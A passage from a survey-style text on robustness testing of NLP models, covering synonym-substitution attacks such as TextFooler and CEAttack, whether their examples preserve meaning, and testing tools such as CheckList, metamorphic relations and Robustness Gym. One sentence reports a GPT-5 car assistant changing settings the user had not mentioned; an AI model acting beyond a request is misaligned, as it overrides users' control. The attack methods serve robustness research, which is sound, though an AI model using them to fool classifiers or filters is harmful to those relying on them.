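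The same paper describes some bad substitutions. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", using a synonym for the wrong sense of "show". Inference is especially sensitive to changes in meaning. If the premise and hypothesis both say that a kid is running, changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis means it no longer follows from the premise.

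### A clearer question for the judges

Morris and colleagues suspected that asking about similarity had made the examples look better than they were, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. They showed crowd workers both versions of a text and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. They required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree").

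TextFooler's examples received an average rating of 3.28, close to "not sure", and those from GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. Each combination of attack and dataset contributed 100 successful examples, and each example received ten ratings.

In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative, as many readers would. Even a single substitution can reverse the meaning. When TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", BERT went from 84% confidence in "negative" to almost 100% in "positive". Limiting the number of edits therefore cannot guarantee validity. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most successful attacks needed only one substitution.

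In 50% of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Some were mistakes that people almost never make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When crowd workers saw a mixture of real and altered film reviews, they correctly labelled 69.2% of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Success under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of the attack, TFAdjusted, with the same search method. They used people's ratings to choose new thresholds, raising the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9 and between whole texts to 0.98. They also rejected any edit that introduced a grammar error.

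| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the rate rose to between 53% and 87%, even with the other two limits in place. Removing only the grammar check added less than two percentage points. TextFooler had evidently depended on replacements that were not close synonyms.

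A weak search could also have explained the low success rate, so Morris and colleagues ran GeneticAttack's more thorough search on MR under the strict limits. It used about 4,400 queries per review instead of 27, but success rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Few substitutions within the strict limits can fool BERT.

The low success rates apply only to close, word-for-word substitutions, so they do not show that BERT is robust to every valid rewording. Automatic thresholds reject some good synonyms as well as bad ones, and neither attack can rephrase a whole sentence.

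Some valid attacks remain even under these limits. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but called it positive when "film" became "films". A reader sees no change of opinion, but BERT has a separate representation for each word, and ordinary training doesn't force it to treat the two alike. Some reviews also lie close to the boundary between labels, where a slight shift is enough to change the prediction. Changing "clever bits" to "clever traits" in a mixed review moved BERT from 61% confidence in "negative" to 57% in "positive".

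### Training on loose and strict examples

Invalid examples can also be harmful as training data. If an edit reverses a review's sentiment but the review keeps its old label, the classifier learns the wrong label.

Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 training reviews in MR, producing 7,382 adversarial examples with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT with five random seeds. Adding TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly, but neither effect was large. The sets differed in size as well as quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of validity.

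Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues suggest that this may have been luck, because their results varied considerably between seeds and Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset. The small classifier in the TextAttack experiment became much more robust, so the benefit may also depend on the model.

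### Changed meaning, same label

An edit can change the meaning of a text without changing the right answer. A sentiment classifier only has to label a review as positive or negative, and a long review contains many clues.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether machine-made substitutions were valid and whether people could make better ones. They asked 43 crowd workers to fool RoBERTa by replacing single words in IMDB reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers could see which words most influenced RoBERTa and how each change affected its confidence. The researchers also ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews, then had other people rate the sentiment of the altered reviews.

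| Source of the edits | Success rate | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Average queries | Altered reviews with more grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

BAE takes its replacements from BERT's predictions for a hidden word. SememePSO uses a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. The query counts cover only successful examples that kept their sentiment, and the count for human participants leaves out the queries needed to show them the influential words.

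People found substitutions with far fewer queries but were worse at keeping the sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives a valid success rate of about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. These figures are rough because the researchers left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating. The results still suggest that nearly all of TextFooler's successes on IMDB were real errors by RoBERTa.

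This is compatible with the low meaning ratings that Morris and colleagues found. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the sentence's meaning. But people who read the whole altered review rated its sentiment 1.0 out of 5, the most negative score, so RoBERTa's positive label was an error even though the edit failed as a paraphrase. In a short review or an inference question, such an edit is more likely to change the correct answer, because one word can determine it.

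Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, reached a less favourable conclusion about sentiment. They asked crowd workers to judge Yelp reviews of at most 50 words, altered by TextFooler or one of two white-box attacks, and concluded that all three attacks sacrificed the original sentiment to some extent in order to succeed. The evidence that stronger attacks consistently lose more sentiment is mixed, though. For TextFooler and a word-replacing version of HotFlip, agreement with the original sentiment was higher at the stronger attack setting. Each setting used only 50 reviews.

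TextFooler did best overall in that comparison, but its examples transferred worst to a BERT classifier. It tends to stop as soon as a text crosses the target model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may lie elsewhere. Transfer was also weak in Jin and colleagues' results on IMDB, where BERT correctly labelled 88% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an older network.

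Xu and colleagues also tried to check quality automatically with a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated strings of jumbled words as highly acceptable.

### The examples rejected from AdvGLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) screened the output of several attacks to build AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of five tasks from the GLUE language benchmarks. They report that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the human judges. That figure overstates the share that people found invalid, because the judges never saw most of the rejected examples.

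A program first discarded examples that did not fool all three models, as well as word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. These filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples. An edit that fools only one model can still reveal a real error in that model.

Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. About 30% to 40% of the examples failed because the workers disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed, so this check removed roughly 50% to 70% in total. The rate may be lower for unfiltered attacks. An edit that changes the right answer should change every model's answer, so requiring the examples to transfer may have left a larger share of invalid ones.

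After both stages, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% on short film reviews and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MNLI. TextBugger, which mainly introduces typos, kept a larger share of its success rate on MNLI, which fell from 69.4% to 8.9%. This fits the earlier evidence that letter edits preserve meaning better than word substitutions.

The surviving examples were still hard for models that weren't used to select them. DeBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, averaged 92.7 on GLUE but only 65.1 on TextFooler's surviving examples. People's accuracy on those examples ranged from 83% to 98% across tasks.

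### A corrected success rate

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argued that the usual success rate exaggerates the danger for two reasons. It counts edits that change the right answer, and it ignores defences that could recognise an altered text. They proposed a stricter measure:

Corrected success rate = (1/|C|) Σ W(x) · U(x) · L(x)

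C is the set of inputs that the model originally answered correctly. W(x) is 1 if the model gets the altered version of x wrong, U(x) is 1 if a detector fails to flag that version as an attack, and L(x) is 1 if the correct label has not changed. Each is otherwise 0, so an attack succeeds only if all three are 1. A detector that flagged everything would reduce the success rate to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often it flags unaltered texts.

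The study tested five attacks on 19 fine-tuned models, ranging from 60 million to about 13 billion parameters, using 100 examples each from MNLI and AG News. The detector was a BERT classifier trained on TextFooler's examples. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI inputs and 0.8% of ordinary AG News inputs. The study used GPT-4 to judge whether an attack had changed the correct label, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%.

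TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. Changed labels explain only part of that fall. On MNLI, TextFooler and two other attacks changed the correct label in about 40% of cases on average. If that share also holds for GPT2-XL, at least 55% of the examples were still genuine errors, and the detector must have caught most of them. The detector had trained on TextFooler's output, which made the task easier, and an attacker could search for edits it misses.

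The corrected rate therefore measures how well an attack works against a model with this detector. It understates the model's own brittleness because it excludes errors on inputs the detector would have blocked. The share of changed labels is more useful for measuring brittleness. On AG News it was only 11% to 32%, probably because changing a few words seldom alters the topic of a news article.

### Synonym attacks on newer models

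TextFooler needs confidence scores, but many commercial language models return only text. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, showed that an attacker can ask the model for them. Their attack, CEAttack, prompts the model for up to 20 guesses and a confidence rating for each, from "lowest" to "highest". It combines the ratings into a score for each label, replaces up to five words with synonyms, and keeps each substitution that lowers the score for the current answer.

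| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: accuracy before | Llama 3 8B: success rate | Mistral 7B: accuracy before | Mistral 7B: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 90.6% | 19.7% | 87.9% | 17.9% |
| AG News | 61.6% | 30.7% | 66.0% | 38.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no reasoning) | 60.2% | 45.7% | 59.9% | 39.3% |

A successful attack took about 11 to 43 queries on average. A baseline that replaced words without optimisation succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases, so the attacks' success depended mostly on feedback from the model.

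These success rates are lower than TextFooler's against BERT, but the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. CEAttack picks words at random and can change at most five. The highest rates also came from tasks on which the models were weak. On StrategyQA they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so many of their correct answers may have been easy to overturn.

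Formento and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model answered wrongly and a program rated the original and altered texts as similar enough. People did not check the labels. In one example, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama changed its answer from positive to negative. The altered phrase is barely English and has lost "refreshingly", a word of praise. The true rate of valid attacks is therefore probably lower than the reported success rate, perhaps much lower.

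*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a word substitution attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using law exam questions in several languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash was relatively robust, especially on multiple-choice questions. But BERT models chose the replacement words without querying Gemini, so the attack was a rule-based transformation, and its results are weak evidence of worst-case accuracy.

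Much of the research on synonym attacks still uses BERT, and defences for it have improved. According to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), a BERT classifier trained with Text-CRS, a 2024 method, was 84.4% accurate on IMDB reviews when attacked with TextFooler. The undefended BERT in Jin and colleagues' experiment scored 13.6%, though the two tests may have used different settings.

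Newer attacks on BERT still have trouble preserving meaning. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check whether attacks limited to very few queries preserve meaning and produce fluent text. On film reviews, the paper's own attack scored highest of the five compared, but only 66% for meaning and 38% for fluency.

Some researchers now check whether the labels still hold before they run the main experiment. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) describes attacks that use a language model to rewrite claims with 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language. An annotator judged 30 rewritten claims for each technique, and the researchers kept only the techniques that preserved the original verdict in more than 80% of cases. The 15 they kept preserved it in 90% of cases. Most of the other claims had become too vague to judge, and few had switched between true and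 false.

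## CheckList and tests built from rules

An attack such as TextFooler produces altered texts one at a time, and a developer has to guess what they have in common. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated that step in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. Their method finds individual failures and turns them into rewrite rules that apply to many inputs.

### From single failures to rewrite rules

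The search starts with paraphrases. Translation models turn a question into Portuguese or French and back into English, which gives several rewordings. The method runs the model under test on these until one changes the answer. To reject poor paraphrases, it scores each rewording x′ of the original x:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

P(x′|x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′, and P(x|x) is the probability that it returns x unchanged. Dividing the first by the second is necessary because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them, so raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences.

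Suppose a model changes its answer when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?" The method proposes the smallest rule that describes the edit, "What → Which", along with narrower rules that include the next word, such as "What color → Which color", or its part of speech, such as "What NOUN → Which NOUN". It tries each rule on many questions and drops those that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time, according to the paraphrase score. "What → Which" fails this check because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?" The method then picks a small set of the remaining rules that causes many failures with little overlap, and a person decides which rules to keep.

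Changing "What" to "Which" before a noun made a visual question-answering model get 3.9% of its previously correct answers wrong. For example, the model called a jet gray when the question began with "What color" and white when it began with "Which color". None of its training questions began with "Which". Doubling the question mark had the same effect on 3% of the correct answers from BiDAF, the reading comprehension model that Jia and Liang had tested.

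The search is an attack because it uses the model's answers, but it produces rule-based transformations, as CatAttack did later. The search found more than people did. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked 26 people with graduate-level training to write their own rules and then vet 20 generated ones for each of two tasks.

| Task | Correct answers flipped, experts' own rules | Correct answers flipped, generated rules they accepted | Minutes writing rules | Minutes vetting rules |
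|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.9 | 10.1 |
| Film review sentiment | 3.3% | 10.9% | 12.9 | 5.4 |

The vetting was essential because the experts accepted, on average, only 8.7 of the 20 picture rules, compared with 17.3 of the 20 sentiment rules. They rejected one rule that replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?"

### The CheckList grid

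Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented CheckList, a testing method and open-source tool, in *Beyond Accuracy*. It relies on people to think of possible failures, but makes the process systematic by having them fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are types of test. The suggested capabilities include vocabulary, negation, handling of names, resistance to typos, the order of events, and working out who did what to whom.

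| Type of test | What the tester provides | Example for a sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple new examples with their correct labels | "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral |
| Invariance | An edit that should leave the output unchanged | Replace one place name with another |
| Directional expectation | An edit and the direction in which the output may move | Add "You are lame"; the text must not become more positive |

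Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. Minimum functionality tests need labels, but one template can provide the same label for many sentences. For the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", the tester lists options for each slot. With 10 negations, 15 positive verbs and 40 things, for example, the tool would generate 10 × 15 × 40 = 6,000 sentences, such as "I didn't love the food", all labelled negative.

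The tool also uses RoBERTa to suggest words for the lists by filling in a blank. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative verbs.

### An invariance test and a directional test

The place-name test uses real tweets to airlines. One tweet asks JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba, and CheckList replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" and runs the classifier on both versions. For BERT and RoBERTa, the researchers treated a probability of positive sentiment above two thirds as positive, below one third as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

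Suppose the probability is 0.70 for Cuba and 0.55 for Canada. The label changes from positive to neutral and the probability moves by 0.15, so the classifier fails. A failure requires both a new label and a change of more than 0.1, so small shifts near a boundary don't count as errors. For example, a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would change the label, but the classifier would pass. Google's commercial system failed this test on 20.8% of cases.

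One directional test adds "You are lame." to a tweet telling US Airways that its service "sucks." The tester doesn't need to know the right score for either version, only that the insult should not make the tweet more positive. CheckList again allows a margin of 0.1, so the classifier passes if the score for positive sentiment rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and fails if it rises to 0.30. Google's system failed on 34.6% of cases when the researchers added negative phrases.

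### Failure rates of five sentiment systems

Ribeiro and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on film reviews, on which the models scored 92.7% and 94.8%. The table gives failure rates as percentages.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
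|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Invariance: change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Invariance: add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Functionality: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
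| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Functionality: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

BERT and RoBERTa did badly on the aircraft sentences because the right answer was "neutral" and their training data had only positive and negative labels. On tests that did not depend on neutral answers, they beat the commercial systems almost every time, even though they were trained on film reviews and the companies advertised theirs for social media.

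The negation results show that a model can have a high average score on a benchmark and still fail on a specific kind of sentence. About 18% of the film review sentences used for validation contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, but it failed 84.8% of the test cases in which the negation came at the end.

Templates can also isolate a bias by swapping the words in two slots. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a larger BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD, on sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. When the woman was the doctor, BERT wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time.

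### Two trials with users

The researchers held a five-hour session with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team already tested its system on public benchmarks and on its own sets for things like negation and emojis. Using CheckList, the team came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it had not known about. This evidence is encouraging but informal, since the researchers helped write the code and there was no comparison group.

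In a controlled trial, 18 people had two hours to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. A third received no help, a third received the list of capabilities, and a third received both the list and the template tool.

| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
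| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. Templates multiplied the number of test cases almost 40-fold but added less than one bug per person, a difference too small to be reliable with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a person who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

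### From a failure to a repair

A developer cannot tell from a single adversarial example why a model failed. When "mooP" makes a news classifier fail, the cause could be capital letters, unfamiliar words or something about that article. A rule such as "What NOUN → Which NOUN" describes a whole group of inputs, so a developer can count how many of them fail, check whether the training data contain any of them, generate more with the right answers, and repeat the test after retraining.

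Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin took the rules that at least 20 of their experts had accepted, applied them to the training data, and retrained both models with the results added. The share of correct answers that the rules flipped fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment. Error rates on ordinary inputs changed by about one percentage point, no more than retraining with a different random seed would produce. But they used the same rules for retraining and testing, so the experiment shows only that those particular faults could be repaired. Training BiDAF on distractors had also seemed to work, but the improvement did not hold when Jia and Liang moved the distractor.

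A developer still learns less when a model breaks a rule than when ordinary software fails a test, because the software failure can usually be traced to a particular piece of code. As Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*, the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of weights. The developer can change the prompt, filter the output or fine-tune the model, but the failure alone doesn't show which of these will work. Terragni also suggests rerunning a set of relations whenever the model or prompt changes and watching for a rise in the failure rate. Some false positives are tolerable for that purpose if their rate stays roughly constant.

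### Missing tests and unnatural sentences

Hand-written tests can find only the faults that someone thought to look for. Microsoft's team wrote tests that CheckList's inventors had not thought of, including tests for hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and for implied negation ("I wish it was good"). Passing a test is also weak evidence that a system lacks the fault being tested. The commercial systems correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this does not mean the systems are fair.

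Automatic search fills some of the gaps, but it also misses some failures. The paraphrase method tends to keep a sentence's structure. It found no valid failure for "Where is the blue van?", but a crowd worker made the model fail by asking for "the blue van's location".

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) applies automatic test generation to a car assistant running GPT-5. The researchers grouped the failures into types after the search, rather than naming types beforehand, and showed them to a BMW specialist, who judged all the types realistic. The most common failure was leaving out part of a request. The assistant also sometimes changed settings that the user had not mentioned.

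Templates can also produce sentences that hardly anyone would write, such as CheckList's "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The commercial systems failed on 98% to 100% of sentences with this pattern. This is a real weakness, but the failure rate doesn't show how often a customer would run into it.

In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) ran CheckList's rules and three word-substitution attacks against BERT classifiers, then had crowd workers judge 500 of the reported failures. The workers found that 57% of the texts were unnatural and 71% had not kept the original meaning. In 44% of cases the correct label had changed, so the reported failure was a false positive. These figures combine all four methods, so they don't show whether CheckList's rules did better than the attacks.

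AEON is a program that filters out bad tests. Changing one word barely affects a similarity score for a whole text, so AEON also compares the few words around each edit. This helps it detect errors such as changing a phone that is "100% charged" to one that is "100% indicted". Filtering with AEON reduced the share of false positives from 44% to 26%.

### False positives in metamorphic tests

The metamorphic study by Cho and colleagues shows how much a rule-based test's quality depends on its rule. The researchers ran 561,267 tests, applying 36 metamorphic relations to question answering, sentence inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction (identifying how two people or things in a text are related). Of the models tested, which are now old, GPT-4 (November 2023 version) violated the relations in 14% of tests, Llama 3.1 70B in 18%, and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model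 Mixtral, in 21%.

The average failure rate was 18%, but rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest came from swapping the two names in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, which should reverse the answer. Cho and colleagues count this among their most useful relations because it also produced few false positives.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software used in the study, reports that false positive rates varied just as widely, from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. Some false positives came from bad edits. A misspelling rule turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise, and replacing "great" with "superb" can make a review more positive. Others came from the program that compared the answers. If a model describes the relation between Charles I and Charles II once as "son" and once as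 "successor", both answers are correct, but the program may report a failure.

Repeating a test does not reliably remove these errors. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the genuine ones and 23% of the false positives recurred in all ten runs. The share was 46% for false positives caused by a bad edit, because rerunning the test does not fix the edit.

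The relations also missed many errors. Based on the labels for the original inputs, the model answered the original input incorrectly in about 37% of tests, but it violated the relation in only about a quarter of those. In another 11% of tests, the model answered the original input correctly but violated the relation, which may indicate an error on the edited input that the original label could not reveal.

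*LLMORPH* gives an example from a newer model, GPT-4o. The model was given a passage about how a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. The passage does not answer this, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". After the tool added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The failure is genuine because the added spaces cannot have changed the meaning.

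Checking the edits before running the models can reduce false positives. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a test set built from 100 problems using only edits that passed a validity check, which left 4,473 altered versions for each model to answer.

### Robustness to linguistic rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers have borrowed too narrow an idea of robustness from image recognition. Under that idea, a model f is robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for everything nearby:

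f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text, and ε is a small distance. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska raise three objections to this definition. First, most points within that distance do not correspond to any words, so a model may fail because of an input that nobody could type. Second, even if x′ must consist of real words, the definition covers only word-for-word changes, such as from "the movie was good" to "the film was nice", but not to "an enjoyable thriller". Third, words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar representations, so the definition can require the same answer for opposite reviews.

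They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule R takes a text and generates a set of new texts that contain some feature of language, such as a negation. The correct answer may change, as long as the new texts still suit the task. If p is the model's performance on the original task and p′ its performance on the new texts, the model is robust to R when:

E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small allowed loss. The model therefore has to answer correctly, not merely give the same answer as before. A classifier that calls both "the movie was good" and "the movie was not good" positive meets the older definition at that point but fails this one.

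In their experiments, small networks that scored about 90% on ordinary film reviews scored 40% to 48% on negated ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT scored 79% on negation, 70% on reviews with mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm. The researchers also trained two types of small network to resist small changes in the word representations. On negated reviews, this training did not help one type and raised the other's score from 38% to at most 50%, no better than guessing.

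Some of their test labels are doubtful, though. One template produces sentences like "This horror movie is not very bad" and labels them positive, while CheckList also accepts "neutral" for a negated criticism. Their definition uses an average, so a model can meet it and still fail on particular texts that an attacker might find. The definition also covers only the chosen rules, so it has the same coverage problem as CheckList.

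These failures were also hard to fix. When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska added negated examples to the training data of 30 small networks, average accuracy on unseen negations rose only from 49% to 55%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 90% to 88%.

### Reworded ordering problems on newer models

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied invariance tests to more recent models. Each problem describes a line of people through statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The reworded version turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles their order. A program generates both versions, which guarantees that the recorded answer is correct and the same for both.

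Let R be the share of pairs in which both answers are right, D the share in which both are wrong, and U the share in which exactly one is right. Then:

average accuracy = R + U/2

agreement = R + D

GPT-5-mini got one version of a problem right and the other wrong in 32.9% of pairs (U), even though its accuracy was similar on the original problems (70.0%) and the reworded ones (72.0%).

On lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's answers to the original and reworded problems agreed in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning, 96.0% at low reasoning effort and 99.4% at high effort. On a separate set with 2,048 people, agreement at high effort was 67.0%, and GPT-5.4 solved 94.0% of the originals and 65.0% of the reworded versions. That set also presented the problems differently, so the longer lines may not be the only cause of the lower agreement.

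The wording of a template affected the results considerably. GPT-4.1 solved 93.1% of the original problems when they used "in front of" and "behind", but only 70.9% when the same problems used "left" and "right". It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right problems, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. A tester who used only one pair of words would have misjudged how well GPT-4.1 handles ordering.

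Jiang and Zhai also tried to fix the fault in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Fine-tuning on correct answers gave perfect scores for the relations used in training but left agreement on the unseen "front" and "behind" problems at 57% to 58%, about where it started. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for consistency between wordings, raised agreement to 73.3%. But for lines of 256 people or more, the retrained model's answers agreed no more often than chance.

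## Robustness Gym and the choice of test when attackers exist

CheckList lets testers write templates but not run attacks, so a developer who wanted both had to combine separate tools. Goel and colleagues put the main kinds of test in one toolkit, Robustness Gym. They also gave advice on which test to run next, a question other tools did not answer.

### Four kinds of test in one tool

| Kind of test | What the tester does | Example |
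|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Selects part of an existing test set | Film reviews of fewer than 50 words |
| Transformation | Edits inputs and checks the response | Replace words with synonyms |
| Attack | Edits inputs to exploit a weakness | Add "aaaabbbb" to the end of reviews so that the model misclassifies them |
| Evaluation set | Uses another dataset or writes new examples | HANS, or new film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist |

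The boundary between transformations and attacks is blurry here. Adding one fixed string to every review is a rule-based transformation, unless someone found the string by searching for one that makes the model fail, in which case it is an attack.

Robustness Gym runs the chosen tests and produces one report showing the model's accuracy on each set of examples and how often it gave each label. In the report for a BERT model trained on SNLI, keyboard typos lowered accuracy and made the model answer "contradiction" much more often. Few developers published such results at the time. In September 2020, Goel and colleagues checked 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found evaluation information for only 6% of them.

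### Advice on choosing a test

The choice of test depends first on the developer's goal. Goel and colleagues suggest subpopulations, paraphrases and evaluation sets such as HANS for checking whether a model relies on shortcuts. They suggest testing for bias with existing bias datasets or with edits that change a person's gender or another sensitive attribute. For security, they recommend attacks, because someone such as a spammer may search for wording that gets past a filter.

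The choice of test also depends on the developer's resources. Testing on subpopulations suits developers with little computing power because it reuses answers the model has already given. Attacks need the most computing power and often some programming skill. Transformations help when new data are hard to get, as with hospital records, because they make new test cases from old ones. Writing a new evaluation set takes a lot of work and may require an expert in the subject.

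These two recommendations can conflict, since a developer worried about spammers may have only a laptop. But some attacks, such as DeepWordBug, need far fewer queries than others, so a small team could run one of those on a small sample.

Goel and colleagues also suggest starting with standard transformations and moving on to harder datasets and attacks if the model does well. This order saves effort, because a model that often fails on random typos will do no better against typos an attacker has chosen. Passing the easy tests is weak evidence of security, though, since HotFlip succeeded against a classifier trained on random letter changes. The researchers recommend keeping old tests and rerunning them whenever the model changes.

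### Three hours with a Salesforce team

Goel and colleagues tried this process in a three-hour video call with one member of the team behind Salesforce's commercial sentiment system. The team had tested the system mainly on its own validation data and was most interested in bias. One researcher shared their screen and ran all the tests on an ordinary laptop.

| Test | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
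| Texts containing any of nine identity-related words | None |
| Texts on particular topics | Up to 18% |
| Four transformations imitating typing errors and paraphrases | 6% |
| A public sentiment dataset | 5% |

The session covered 172 subpopulations, and the system did significantly worse on 12 of them. All four transformations also lowered its performance. The researchers ran no attack. They could not query the system directly, so they sent examples to the team member, who returned the predictions. That works for a batch of rule-based edits, but in an attack, each edit depends on the system's prediction for the previous one.

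The single session showed that low-effort tests can find weaknesses in a commercial product in an afternoon. It had no comparison group, unlike CheckList's trial with 18 people, so it doesn't establish whether Robustness Gym finds more faults than other tools. The team member gave the tool the top rating for ease of use, but had watched someone else operate it.

The 12 weak subpopulations also need checking on fresh data. With 172 comparisons, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about nine by chance, and the account of the session doesn't define "significantly". A low score on a topic may also mean texts on that topic are hard for anyone to label. The transformations are better evidence of brittleness because they compare the system's answers on the same texts before and after an edit.

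### Attack methods as a standard evaluation

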